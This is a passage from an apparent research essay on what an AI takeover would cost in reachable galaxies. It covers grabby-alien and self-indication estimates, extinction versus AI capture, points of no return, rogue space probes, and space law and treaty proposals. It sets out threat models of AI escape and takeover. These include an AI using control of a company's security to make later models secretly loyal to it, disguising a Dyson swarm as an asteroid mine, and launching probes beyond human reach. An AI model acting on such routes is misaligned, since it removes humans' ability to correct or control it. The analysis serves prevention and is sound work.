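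If Torres is right, V_human may be much lower than Bostrom assumed, and losing the stars would matter less. V_AI might also be low, because an AI's colonies could drift apart and fight just as human ones could. An AI that kept all its copies identical might avoid these wars, but only by imposing the uniformity that Ćirković dreads. Torres's argument is also a case for a long delay, which an AI takeover would not provide. Humans who kept control could leave the galaxies empty for a million years while they worked out how to settle them peacefully, losing about one part in 5,000 of what they could reach. They would not have that choice if an AI had already launched.

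## How other civilisations change the size of the loss

Bostrom's estimate of astronomical waste treats the stars as unused until someone from Earth settles them. If alien civilisations are also spreading, they will take many of those stars whatever happens on Earth. An AI from Earth would then capture far less than the whole affectable universe. But some of what it captured would otherwise have gone to aliens, who might have used it well.

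### The grabby model

No astronomer has found an alien civilisation, so estimates of how common they are depend on indirect evidence. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the evidence that humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe and that we see no sign of aliens in the sky. Its model covers only "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet one another. Civilisations that never expand or that die out early could be much more common.

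The model has three parameters. Two of them describe how often grabby civilisations begin, and when. In any region about the size of a galaxy, the chance that one has begun by time t, if no other has arrived first, is

(t/k)ⁿ,

where t is the time since the Big Bang, k sets how common these civilisations are, and n sets how steeply the chance rises. The third parameter is the speed at which they all expand.

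The power n comes from a theory of evolution that Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. He supposed that evolution must pass several "hard steps" to produce a civilisation. Each would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable, and the origin of life may be one of them. If there are n hard steps, the chance of passing them all grows as the nth power of the time available, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell usually needs several unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

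Earth's history gives a rough value for n, the number of hard steps. On a planet that passes every hard step in time, each step tends to take about as long as the habitable time left over. Earth should stay habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

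With a power that high, humans seem to have appeared very early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the sun, and some will last two thousand times as long, so life around them would have much longer to pass the hard steps. If planets can stay habitable for a trillion years, we are among the first 1 per cent of civilisations to appear. Even if none stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, with six hard steps we are in roughly the first 11 per cent.

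Grabby civilisations would explain this. If they will soon fill the universe and prevent new civilisations from arising in the space they hold, then every civilisation that finds itself in empty space must have appeared before that happens, as we did. Hanson and colleagues therefore treat today's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation, which fixes k. They say this works even if humans never expand, because our date is still evidence about when such civilisations could begin.

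We see no grabby civilisations in the sky, which suggests that any that exist expand quickly. If a civilisation began a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light, people on Earth could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 99 per cent of light speed, they could see it for only about 10 million years. So if grabby civilisations were slow, we would probably see some of them, and most would look far larger than the full moon. Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light. This inference fails if the changes they make are too subtle for our telescopes to detect.

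### How much an Earth-born civilisation would get

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe by volume. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and a civilisation that started expanding from Earth soon would meet its first neighbour in about 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see these civilisations because the light from their territories has not reached us.

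Hanson and colleagues estimate that there is roughly one grabby civilisation per million galaxies. A civilisation from Earth, whether humans or an AI ran it, would therefore end up with about a million galaxies instead of Ord's 20 billion. Hanson and colleagues assume about twice as many galaxies in a given volume as Ord does, so by their count the affectable universe contains about 38 billion, and a million galaxies is one part in 38,000. By Ord's lower estimate of the total number of stars, that share would still contain more than 10¹⁶ stars.

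Other models predict territories of quite different sizes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) includes more uncertainty about which planets can support life. In the simulated world that best fits our observations, civilisations expand at 80 per cent of light speed, and a civilisation from Earth gets about 0.1 per cent of the affectable universe, or roughly 20 million galaxies by Ord's count.

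Uncertainty about whether we have any neighbours matters even more. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that we have neighbours and would get a million galaxies, and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone. A civilisation that was alone and kept up 80 per cent of light speed could reach about half of the affectable universe. The chance of being alone then contributes about 2,000 times as much to the expected number of galaxies as the chance of having neighbours. Someone who cares about that expected number should therefore divide Ord's figure by about 20, rather than 38,000, unless they are nearly certain that the neighbours exist.

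### Estimates from the self-indication assumption

The physicist Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He uses the self-indication assumption, under which we should favour a theory of the universe in proportion to the number of observers in our situation it predicts. This favours theories in which civilisations are common. But if expanding civilisations were too common, they would have overrun nearly every galaxy by now, and few observers would find themselves in an otherwise empty one.

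These two effects determine the answer almost completely. Let x be the average number of expanding civilisations that would have had time to reach a randomly chosen place by now, if none got in another's way. The share of the universe that is still empty is e⁻ˣ. Olson starts with a prior that gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, so it is proportional to 1/x. The number of observers like us is proportional to x, for the civilisations that arise, times e⁻ˣ, for the space still open to them. Multiplying gives

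(1/x) × x × e⁻ˣ = e⁻ˣ.

The average empty share over this distribution is exactly one half. Olson's assumptions therefore imply that expanding civilisations already hold about half of the universe, close to the figure Hanson and colleagues infer from how early humanity appeared in cosmic history.

Olson also calculates the chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from Earth as 1 − v³, where v is the civilisations' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The chance is about 88 per cent at half the speed of light, 49 per cent at 80 per cent and 3 per cent at 99 per cent. If a complete survey found nothing, the expected share of the universe that expanding civilisations hold today would fall to about 11 per cent if they expand at half the speed of light, or 34 per cent if they expand at 80 per cent of it. They would still fill most of the rest later, and by Olson's formula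 about 5 per cent of the universe would stay empty for ever in the first case and about 1 per cent in the second.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use the same approach to ask how fast anyone can travel and how often civilisations like ours go on to expand. If expansion is slow or rare, more galaxies stay empty for longer, and more observers like us can arise in them. The self-indication assumption therefore favours slow travel, weighting each speed v by 1/v³. In their example, someone who initially thinks top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed are equally likely should be 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed after applying the assumption. A perfect survey that found nobody would exactly cancel this shift.

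The assumption also lowers the chance that a civilisation at our stage ever expands, and no survey can offset this effect. Olson and Ord take it as a reason to be more worried about human survival. But it is only a weak reason to expect an AI takeover in particular, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through the galaxies would count in their model as a successful expansion. Only disasters that leave nobody to expand, or an AI that doesn't expand, would keep the galaxies empty.

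### Objections to both approaches

The Center on Long-Term Risk tried to reproduce the result of Hanson and colleagues and could not. It thinks they implicitly rely on the self-sampling assumption, a rival principle which says that we should reason as if we were a random draw from the civilisations that actually exist. The Center finds an 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, using that principle and its middle set of starting assumptions. The chance falls to 64 per cent under more optimistic assumptions about life and rises to 92 per cent under more pessimistic ones.

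The two analyses disagree because a deadline is only one way to explain why humans are early. Perhaps there were few hard steps, or perhaps planets around long-lived stars can't support complex life, in which case most civilisations would appear at about the time we did. If someone proved that those planets are habitable, the self-sampling assumption would again favour grabby neighbours. Hanson and colleagues answer that life on such planets doesn't have to follow the path it took on Earth. An ocean world, for example, would avoid most of the problems that astronomers expect there.

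They also admit that their model is probably too simple. It assumes that galaxies are spread evenly through space, that every civilisation expands at the same speed, and that no part of a civilisation ever stops or dies. They warn that the power law fits worst if humans are among the first civilisations to appear, so their estimates of the largest territories and longest waiting times are the least reliable.

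Civilisations might not keep expanding for billions of years. As evidence that they would, Hanson and colleagues point to species and cultures on Earth, which tend to move into empty territory whenever they can. Olson adds that a single launch is enough to start an expansion, so a civilisation stays at home only if everyone in it agrees to. This reasoning is weaker for a civilisation in which one AI makes all the decisions, because that AI could decide not to expand.

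The self-indication assumption has a different weakness, illustrated by the "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment. The philosopher is so sure that the universe must contain more observers that he keeps betting on it as experimental evidence against him accumulates. Olson's result is somewhat similar, since it hardly changes with the history of planet formation or with one's initial uncertainty, and he says this might be a reason for suspicion. He calls the assumption the weakest link in his argument and would not be very surprised if another principle proved better. Olson and Ord suggest that if very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, the assumption, or the model they combine it with, is probably wrong.

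A third approach concerns how people should act rather than what they should believe. In a large enough universe, exact copies of us face the same choices, and under some decision theories we should choose as if we were choosing for all of them. Worlds with many copies then matter more to the decision. Center on Long-Term Risk finds that a total utilitarian who reasons this way should act as if about 40 expanding civilisations will arise in a volume the size of the affectable universe. It notes that Lukas Finnveden concluded in 2019 that such a person should assume there will be neighbours. By Ord's count, an equal split among 40 civilisations would give each about 500 million galaxies, so even people who agree that we have neighbours can disagree by a factor of several hundred about how many galaxies are at stake.

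### Delay at a contested border

In an empty universe, a civilisation that delays expansion by a year loses about one part in 5 billion of what it could have reached. If it has neighbours, it also loses territory that they reach first because of the delay. Hanson and colleagues give no figure for this additional loss, but it can be roughly calculated from their numbers.

Two civilisations that set out at the same time and speed meet halfway. If one of them starts a year late, the other gains v light years, and the border moves by half of that towards the latecomer. For a roughly spherical territory of radius r light years, with neighbours on every side, the share lost each year is about

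3 × (v/2)/r.

At the density that Hanson and colleagues use, a million galaxies fill a sphere with a radius of about 490 million light years. At 80 per cent of light speed, the loss is therefore about one part in 410 million a year. The table gives results for their whole range at this speed.

| Final territory | Share of affectable universe | Radius | Loss from a year's delay | Delay that costs 1% |
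|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 galaxies | 1 part in 380,000 | 230 million light years | 1 part in 190 million | 2 million years |
| 1 million galaxies | 1 part in 38,000 | 490 million light years | 1 part in 410 million | 4 million years |
| 30 million galaxies | 1 part in 1,300 | 1.5 billion light years | 1 part in 1.3 billion | 13 million years |
| No neighbours | about half | 13.2 billion light years | 1 part in 5 billion | 50 million years |

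For a territory of a million galaxies, having neighbours thus makes the share of resources lost to delay about twelve times as large. That share is still very small. Assuming that a takeover would lose everything, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a takeover by 1/400,000 of a percentage point.

Delay loses fewer galaxies when a civilisation has neighbours. Losing one part in 410 million of a million galaxies each year is about one galaxy every 400 years, compared with Ord's three galaxies a year in an empty universe. The neighbour gets the galaxies lost at a border, so if aliens make half as good use of a galaxy as humans would, the loss of value is half as large as if those galaxies went unused.

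Other civilisations matter more when the delay is very long. If a civilisation expanding from Earth would meet its first neighbour after 200 million to 2 billion years, that neighbour would reach Earth after roughly 400 million to 4 billion years if nobody had left Earth. Humans who waited 4 billion years would therefore probably find every star outside the solar system already taken, whereas in an empty universe they would still have nearly half of it left to settle.

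### Who would settle the stars instead

Extinction and AI takeover are no longer equally bad for the long-term future if another civilisation might take humanity's place. If every human died and nothing from Earth replaced them, aliens might eventually settle the galaxies we would have taken. Center on Long-Term Risk points out that those resources could still go to good use if the aliens shared our values. An AI that had captured the same galaxies would keep the aliens out if it could defend its borders.

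Let the value of a human civilisation in our region be 1, let p be the chance that aliens would settle the region if nobody from Earth did, and let a be the value of what they would do with it. The losses, compared with human settlement, are then

loss from extinction = 1 − p × a

loss from AI capture = 1 − V_AI,

where V_AI is the value of the AI's civilisation on the same scale. Suppose that p and a are both 0.5 and that the AI's civilisation is worthless. Extinction then loses 0.75, because the aliens make up for a quarter of the value. Capture loses the full 1, so it is a third worse. The table shows how this changes with the assumptions about aliens.

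| Chance that aliens settle our region | Value of alien settlement | Loss from extinction | Loss from capture by a worthless AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 84% | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 84% | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

Maxime Riché gives the highest chance in the table. In a series of forum posts in 2025, he argued that other civilisations would recover at least 84 per cent of the resources humans would otherwise have used. He concludes that people who care about the long-term future should give less priority to preventing extinction and more to making AI safe. Anyone who accepts the self-sampling estimate of an 85 per cent chance that we are alone should put the figure at 15 per cent or less, in which case aliens hardly change how the two priorities compare.

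The value of alien settlement is even harder to estimate than its probability. Humans might expect to value an alien civilisation less than their own because it would share fewer of their values. The aliens may also have lost control of their own AIs. For example, if aliens who kept control would do 80 per cent as well as humans, but 40 per cent of expanding civilisations were worthless AIs that had replaced their makers, the average value would be 0.48 times that of human settlement. If the average is below zero, as in the last row, a worthless AI from Earth would do some good by keeping the aliens out, so extinction would be worse than takeover by that AI.

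If the AI's civilisation had some value, the gap between capture and extinction would narrow. In the example with p and a at 0.5, capture is worse than extinction only if V_AI is below 0.25. Christiano's rough guess for V_AI was also 25 per cent, which would make capture and extinction equally bad.

A new intelligent species on Earth could also replace us. Complex life here has about 1.1 billion years left, so a disaster that killed only humans would leave plenty of time for another species to evolve, unless one of the hard steps lies between other animals and a technological civilisation. If a successor set out 100 million years from now, it would have lost about 2 per cent of an empty universe, or 22 per cent of a territory of a million galaxies surrounded by neighbours.

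Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance of such a successor and that it would do half as well as humans. Ignoring the delay, the chance that either the successor or aliens would use our region rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the loss from extinction falls from 0.75 to about 0.63. An AI takeover would probably rule out this kind of replacement too, because the AI would either burn the biosphere, leaving nothing to evolve, or spare it but have little reason to let a rival develop.

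### The harm to aliens

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI could destroy the civilisation that made it and then become a grabby civilisation itself. To civilisations in other galaxies, a misaligned AI from Earth would be one more expanding power that takes whatever it reaches first. The million galaxies it captured would include many that its neighbours would otherwise have settled, and those neighbours would have had no say in how humans built it.

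Aliens would be worse off under the AI than if humanity died out, but they may be no worse off than under human expansion, because humans settling the same galaxies would shut them out too. The takeover adds to their loss only if humans would have treated them better, perhaps by leaving them some of the unclaimed galaxies or by trading with them. If humans would have given a tenth of the region to neighbours who arrived late, those neighbours would lose about 100,000 galaxies because of the takeover.

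Civilisations that never expand would be more vulnerable. Hanson and colleagues leave open how many of these there are for each grabby one. If there were a thousand, about a thousand would arise in a typical territory of a million galaxies before anyone settled it. If each lasted only a million years, most would be gone before an AI's probes arrived. But the probes could wipe out any that remained, and would prevent others from arising. A human civilisation could leave planets with life on them alone while giving up very little, since nearly all the matter and energy in a galaxy is elsewhere. A misaligned AI would give up just as little, but it would spare those planets only if it cared about what lived there.

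Neighbouring civilisations could keep the territory they already held if it was hard to conquer, but otherwise contact could lead to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a simple case in which every civilisation fights for all the space within reach, the chance of winning is proportional to the territory held, and the winner takes everything. An AI from Earth with a tenth of the settled space would have a 10 per cent chance of taking the other nine-tenths from its neighbours. The Center suggests that people who want to influence the far future could try to design AI systems that are less likely to get into such conflicts. Designers would have to do this before a takeover, and it would be worth doing even for an AI that might escape their control, because its neighbours would have to live with it for billions of years.

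## When human correction stops being possible

A point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer change who controls a given stock of resources. It can come at different times for different resources. An AI could take Earth from humans without yet having taken Andromeda, and humans who won Earth back might still reach Andromeda first. The table lists four candidate points of no return and what could still rescue humans after each.

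| Event | What could still give humans the stars | When that chance ends |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes over Earth | The AI breaks down, loses a war or changes its mind | Mostly when fast probes leave |
| A single slow probe leaves | Faster human probes get to its destination first, or destroy the young colony | Some decades after it arrives |
| Probes leave in all directions at the practical speed limit | The probes obey an order to stop, or fail on the way | At once, if they accept no orders and seldom fail |
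| A probe arrives | An attack before the colony has defences, or a gift from its owner | Perhaps 20 to 40 years later, except for gifts |

An AI's arrival at a star system settles ownership of that system only. For the whole reachable universe, the main candidates for the point of no return are the AI's takeover of Earth and its launch of fast spacecraft. Which one it is depends on how likely the AI was to lose control of Earth after taking it.

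### How brief control can become permanent

MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for short-term control that can be used to gain longer-lasting control. He took it from an idea in research on ageing. If medicine ever adds more than a year to life expectancy every year, people alive then could live indefinitely, even if nobody has yet invented a treatment that stops ageing. MacAskill similarly concludes that the point of no return might come well before anyone has the tools for permanent control.

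An AI could become impossible for humans to stop before it can build a space probe. It might control a company's computer security for six months, use that time to make the company's next models secretly loyal to it, and then wait while governments installed those models in their armies.

In this example, the AI faces the same falling risks as the new colony described earlier, starting with a 10 per cent chance of losing Earth in the first 10 years and 5 per cent in the next 20. Humans regain control whenever the AI loses it, and a fast launch ends any chance of humans claiming the stars. The table shows how much of that chance remains before the launch.

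| Time between takeover and launch | Chance of recovery that the launch removes |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| 10 years | 10% |
| 30 years | 5% |
| 70 years | 2.5% |
| 150 years | 1.2% |

If the takeover had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and humans were sure to keep control without it, their chance of ending up in control was 59 per cent beforehand. The takeover cuts that chance to 19 per cent, and a launch 30 years later removes the 5 per cent that remains by then. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by the event that most reduces uncertainty, so under their definition the takeover is the decisive event.

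With a weaker AI, the launch would matter more than the takeover. If the AI had a 60 per cent chance of eventually losing control of Earth and launched at once, the takeover would cut humans' chance from 80 to 60 per cent, and the launch would cut it from 60 per cent to zero. The launch therefore matters most when an AI with weak control of Earth can launch quickly. These conditions are unlikely to occur together, because a fast launch needs a huge industry, and an AI that could build one undisturbed would probably have firm control of Earth.

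There is a risk of dating the decisive moment too early. An early event can be necessary for a later outcome without making it likely, and only an event that makes the outcome likely is a point of no return. MacAskill thinks even the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have shaped the very long-term future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal values into the institutions that follow. But in 1787 almost any outcome was still possible, so the Constitution would not count as the point of no return.

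### Control of the sun's energy

Stone, who warned that interstellar travel would probably doom the long-term future, suggests another candidate for when correction stops being possible in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. He divides the contest into control of Earth, control of the solar system through a Dyson swarm, and control of the galaxy. He guesses that events on Earth will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and events in the solar system about 30 per cent, leaving almost nothing for interstellar travel to settle.

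Stone compares two rivals to explain why the sun matters more than the stars. One sends a spacecraft to build a swarm at Alpha Centauri, while the other first builds a swarm around the sun. Without a swarm, the first rival has to push its craft with lasers on or near Earth, and perhaps use lasers to slow it down too. The second can block the beam during launch, leaving the craft slow, or during braking, so that it flies past its target. The first rival could use rockets instead, but Stone says that getting the trip much below 100 years would be extremely hard.

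It would be difficult to catch up with whoever started building the swarm first. In Stone's model, the first builder's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years. If it started with 500 million dollars' worth of collectors, a rival starting four years later would need 40 billion dollars' worth to match it. The leader could also build closer to the sun and shade its rival's collectors.

Several readers of the post doubted that the contest would get that far. One argued that industry has so much room to grow on Earth that somebody would gain a decisive advantage before going into space. Another pointed out that anyone able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth, so no rival would sit idle for a year while the leader pulled ahead. Stone accepts that the solar-system stage may not matter much, though he thinks a weaker party could overtake a stronger one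 by putting all its resources into expanding through space while the other was busy on Earth.

For a misaligned AI, the first two stages may merge. An AI that controlled Earth could take its time building the swarm. One that had escaped into space with a small factory would have to hide its work, and Stone is only about 20 per cent sure that anyone could do this, by posing as an asteroid miner or working on the far side of the sun. If it succeeded, it might control the sun before it controlled Earth, and humans would lose access to the stars while still running their own governments.

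### When an AI already holds Earth

Suppose an AI has disarmed every government, runs the world's industry and watches people closely enough to prevent a revolt. Until it launches spacecraft to other stars, humans could still end up with those stars if the AI broke down, split into factions that destroyed one another, or changed its mind. If it broke down 200 years after the takeover, only about one part in 25 million of the reachable universe would have moved out of reach, leaving nearly all of it to any survivors.

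A fast launch removes the first two possibilities, because the probes no longer depend on events on Earth. Survivors of a breakdown would inherit the solar system, but it would be surrounded by colonies that the breakdown had not affected. If the probes took orders, the AI could still change its mind and correct its mistake long after humans had lost the power to do so.

If the AI launched slow probes, humans who recovered in time could still overtake them. If it killed everyone, no human could benefit from its later failure, so the launch would take nothing more from humanity. The launch would still matter to aliens, or to any new species that might otherwise have evolved on Earth.

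Most of the steps people could take in this case would have to come before the takeover. MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence and let people keep a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it ran everything outside the solar system. It might also do something worthwhile with the stars. He also lists an aim for designers that he calls modesty. An AI that gained little from more resources would have little reason to take over the world, and presumably even less to expand to the galaxies. He admits that relying on an AI's good character has a weakness, because designers who fail so badly that their AI takes over have probably also failed to give it good goals.

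### When a rogue system launches and humans keep Earth

Humans can more easily correct a launch if the AI that ordered it has lost, or never won, the struggle on Earth. Suppose a rogue AI launches one small probe by rocket, and humans then shut down every copy of the AI they can find. The probe would take about 100 years to reach Alpha Centauri at the speed Stone considers hard to beat.

A human craft at 20 per cent of light speed would need 21 years, so it could leave as late as year 79 and still arrive first. Stone expects battles between spacecraft around a newly settled star to favour the attacker at first. He thinks this might last about 20 years, until the colony could build a simple Dyson swarm, after which the defender would have the advantage. Humans who left by year 99 would therefore have some chance of retaking the system even if they arrived second.

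Humans might not know where a rogue probe had gone, so they would have to send a guard to each of the roughly one hundred stars within 20 light years of the sun. They would have time, because the rogue probe would need about 470 years to travel 20 light years and a guard would need only 100. But if nobody noticed the launch, the probe could be well established before anyone looked for it.

For everything beyond the nearest stars, the point of no return is the colony's first launch of fast probes. If a single slow rocket arrived in year 100 and its colony took 40 years to build a large enough swarm, the colony could send fast probes to other galaxies in about year 140, more than a century after the original escape. Humans would lose most of the reachable universe to the colony unless they stopped it or launched fast probes of their own by then.

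Humans would lose very little by waiting if nobody else were competing, but with a rogue probe at large they could not spend a thousand years deciding how to settle the galaxy. They would have to send out powerful machines within decades, and might make their own irreversible mistake. Guards instructed only to occupy a site and destroy any intruder would be safer than full colonies, but people would still have to trust them after already building one untrustworthy AI.

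### When people launch too soon

Probes can also lock in a mistake without any AI takeover. A government might order an obedient AI to settle the galaxies according to an official philosophy that its citizens reject a century later. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes a sudden wave of launches as a pivotal moment because the values and forms of government that the probes carry from Earth could last for an extraordinarily long time.

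How much of this people could correct depends almost entirely on whether the probes accept messages after launch. Suppose the senders discover their mistake 100 years after launching probes at 99 per cent of light speed. In nearby galaxies, a correction would arrive no more than 100 years after the probes. If the colonies followed it, they would lose at most that much of a future lasting perhaps billions of years, though the correction could not undo any suffering they had caused or bring back any native life they had destroyed. If the probes accepted no messages and were travelling at the practical speed limit, no one could correct the mistake after launch.

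80,000 Hours suggests international agreements that would require uncrewed missions to have some way of responding to messages from Earth. This would protect against a foolish launch, but if an AI later took over Earth, it could use the same channel to command every colony. It could gain control of thousands of years of settlement in the time a signal takes to travel. The senders could reduce this danger by designing the channel to accept orders to halt but not new goals, or by having it close after a fixed period, though either limit would make honest mistakes harder to fix.

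People would also have to agree on who may send a correction. Rival groups on a divided Earth might each send one and denounce the others as fraudulent. And people may never want to correct a mistake. If they have designed their children, or edited their own minds, to go on believing the official philosophy, nobody will send a correction even though the channel is still open.

### Proposals to keep the decision open

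MacAskill wants to delay large-scale space mining and space settlement so that no country or company can grab the resources during an intelligence explosion. Governments could do this through outright bans, licences that need approval from several countries, or looser norms. The rules might take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy growing to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. For example, he proposes that, this century, no single country or company may harness most of the sun's output or claim most of the accessible stars and galaxies.

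Delaying expansion would require every power able to launch to agree, and each would fear that another was cheating. MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to wait. He sees some hope that countries could agree to slow the intelligence explosion and the industrial growth that would follow. Factories and power stations are visible, most leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, and a country that caught its rival cheating could respond in kind. Activity in space might be harder to see, so an agreement to delay expansion could fail as in Stone's scenario, where a swarm is disguised as an asteroid mine. Inspectors would need to check activity around the asteroids, and no treaty now gives them the power to do so.

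**Ord's clause.** A much smaller step, which MacAskill credits to Toby Ord, is to add a sentence to new space laws and treaties. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement. An alternative version would allow such travel only when others had verified that its purpose was scientific. MacAskill thinks the sentence could be added without much resistance, since hardly any government has plans for other stars. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that countries care so little about the distant future that they may readily accept long-term rules to look cooperative.

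The scientific exception would need careful wording. Ivliev's 10-kilogram seed could look much like a research probe, and nobody could inspect it after it left. A rule based on what a craft can do, such as whether it can copy itself, would be harder to evade than one based on its purpose.

MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. He also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. In a society of fast digital minds, a law could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set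 number of years.

Letting a launch permission expire after 20 years would not bring back the probes that left under it. And if a ban expired because negotiators were deadlocked, anyone could launch. A ban would be safer if it stayed in force until countries agreed to replace it, with only the details of the rules coming up for renewal. MacAskill himself warns that renewals could lead to expensive struggles for influence.

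Ord and others have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs to work out what to do with the universe. Stone puts the chance of solving the hard moral problems at 10 to 30 per cent, and expects most of the successes to involve an aligned superintelligence. He also reports some objections to a coordinated plan: that competition and conflict have driven much of the moral progress so far, and that an authority strong enough to hold everyone back for centuries could become a tyranny.

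The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* recommends a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and everyone eventually gets a share of space. The plan would forbid slavery and torture everywhere. In the discussion of the plan, one reader estimates each share at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies by Ord's count. Another worries that religious believers will tell their AIs to keep them faithful and will compete to show the strongest commitment. Dividing space fairly could then lock in the beliefs of billions of people before they had reflected much on them.

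One possible compromise, based on MacAskill's probes that wait for instructions, is to send machines to occupy distant sites and leave the stars there untouched until humans decide how to use them. This would protect the sites from rivals and aliens who might otherwise take them during the delay. It would work best if many countries controlled the probes jointly. If one country sent them, the others would see it as an attempt to seize the universe, even if that country promised to be reasonable later.

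Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent guard that stayed more powerful than anyone in the new colony. The guard would stop the colony from seizing other people's stars, building weapons that could destroy the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. It would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself, and would otherwise let the inhabitants live as they liked. Local guards are necessary because punishment from another galaxy would arrive millions of years late.

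The guards would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a universal vote. This could work around nearby stars, but collecting votes from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years. Forethought also suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach.

Forethought admits that sending the guards would itself be a lock-in event, and that a fault shared by all of them would be a disaster. Using several designs helps only in part. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, so that a single design leaves a 1 per cent chance that every guard is flawed. With ten designs, that chance practically disappears, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to almost 10 per cent. This is a good trade if the worst outcome is losing a tenth of the colonies, but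 a terrible one if a single rogue colony could destroy the universe.

Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. That condition is demanding. If the guards had absolute power over their colonies and slightly wrong goals, people would in effect have organised an AI takeover in every star system at once.

### Why these rules would not bind an AI in control

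Laws depend on somebody who can enforce them by refusing a licence, inspecting a factory, or sending the police. They can restrain companies, governments, and AIs trained to obey the law. But an AI that had taken over Earth would control enforcement itself, so nobody could force it to keep a promise, though it might do so for its own reasons.

Rules adopted before a takeover could still affect what the AI inherited. If humans had delayed heavy industry in space, the AI would have to build it after the takeover, which would give humans more time to benefit if the AI failed. With the falling risks used above, moving the launch from 10 years after the takeover to 30 would raise humans' chance of recovering the stars by about 4.5 percentage points. That estimate depends entirely on invented numbers and on some humans surviving. Keeping space industry small might also help prevent a takeover,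 by denying a rogue AI a large factory far from human supervision.

### Space law as it stands

The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. On a plain reading, a country could not own Mercury or Alpha Centauri, however early it got there.

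The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 gives American citizens and companies the right to own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids, the Moon and other bodies, but states that the United States is not thereby claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and Japan and the United Arab Emirates also recognise such rights. The usual argument for these rights is economic. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), from the Economic Report of the President, argues that people will invest in space only if they can expect to keep what their investment produces.

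The United States and its partners took the same position in the Artemis Accords, a 2020 set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. The Accords state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around each country's operations, where others should coordinate to avoid interference. The 1979 Moon Agreement, which called lunar resources the common heritage of mankind, would have been far more restrictive, but the major space powers did not join it.

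The difference between owning ground and owning what comes out of it makes sense for a small mine but stops making sense at the scale of a Dyson swarm. A company that dug up an entire asteroid would own all of it without claiming the asteroid, and the same reasoning could apply to a planet. Stone says that building a Dyson swarm is completely legal now, since companies may mine asteroids and NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects sunlight in orbit around the sun. MacAskill is more cautious and says nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. A swarm that left no sunlight for anyone else would look very much like appropriation by use. But no court has considered the question, and it is hard to see how one could enforce its judgment against the swarm's owner.

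Physical possession may matter more than the treaty even on the Moon. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports serious concerns that the first country to establish itself there could keep others out, despite the ban. The contest has since sped up. According to the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race*, NASA announced a $20 billion initiative in March 2026 to build a permanent lunar outpost, and China plans a base by the mid-2030s. More than 60 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, while China and Russia are gathering partners for a rival research station.

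Treaties have not kept pace. A United Nations working group is debating whether the world needs a shared approach to space resources, and the Belfer Center expects more national laws and voluntary norms in the near term rather than new treaties. NASA has bought small amounts of lunar soil to build a legal record in favour of ownership. The first large claims will probably rely on these precedents, even though they cover only a few kilograms of soil.

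Computing in orbit could set precedents for the use of sunlight. Stone points to Google's Project Suncatcher and to Elon Musk's talk of thousands of solar-powered AI satellites, and expects the rules that companies and governments work out for such projects to carry over to any future Dyson swarm. Even thousands of these satellites would collect a negligible share of the sun's output, but they could matter legally if regulators accept, without discussing it, that whoever gets to the sunlight first may take as much as they like.

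### Whether space rules are premature

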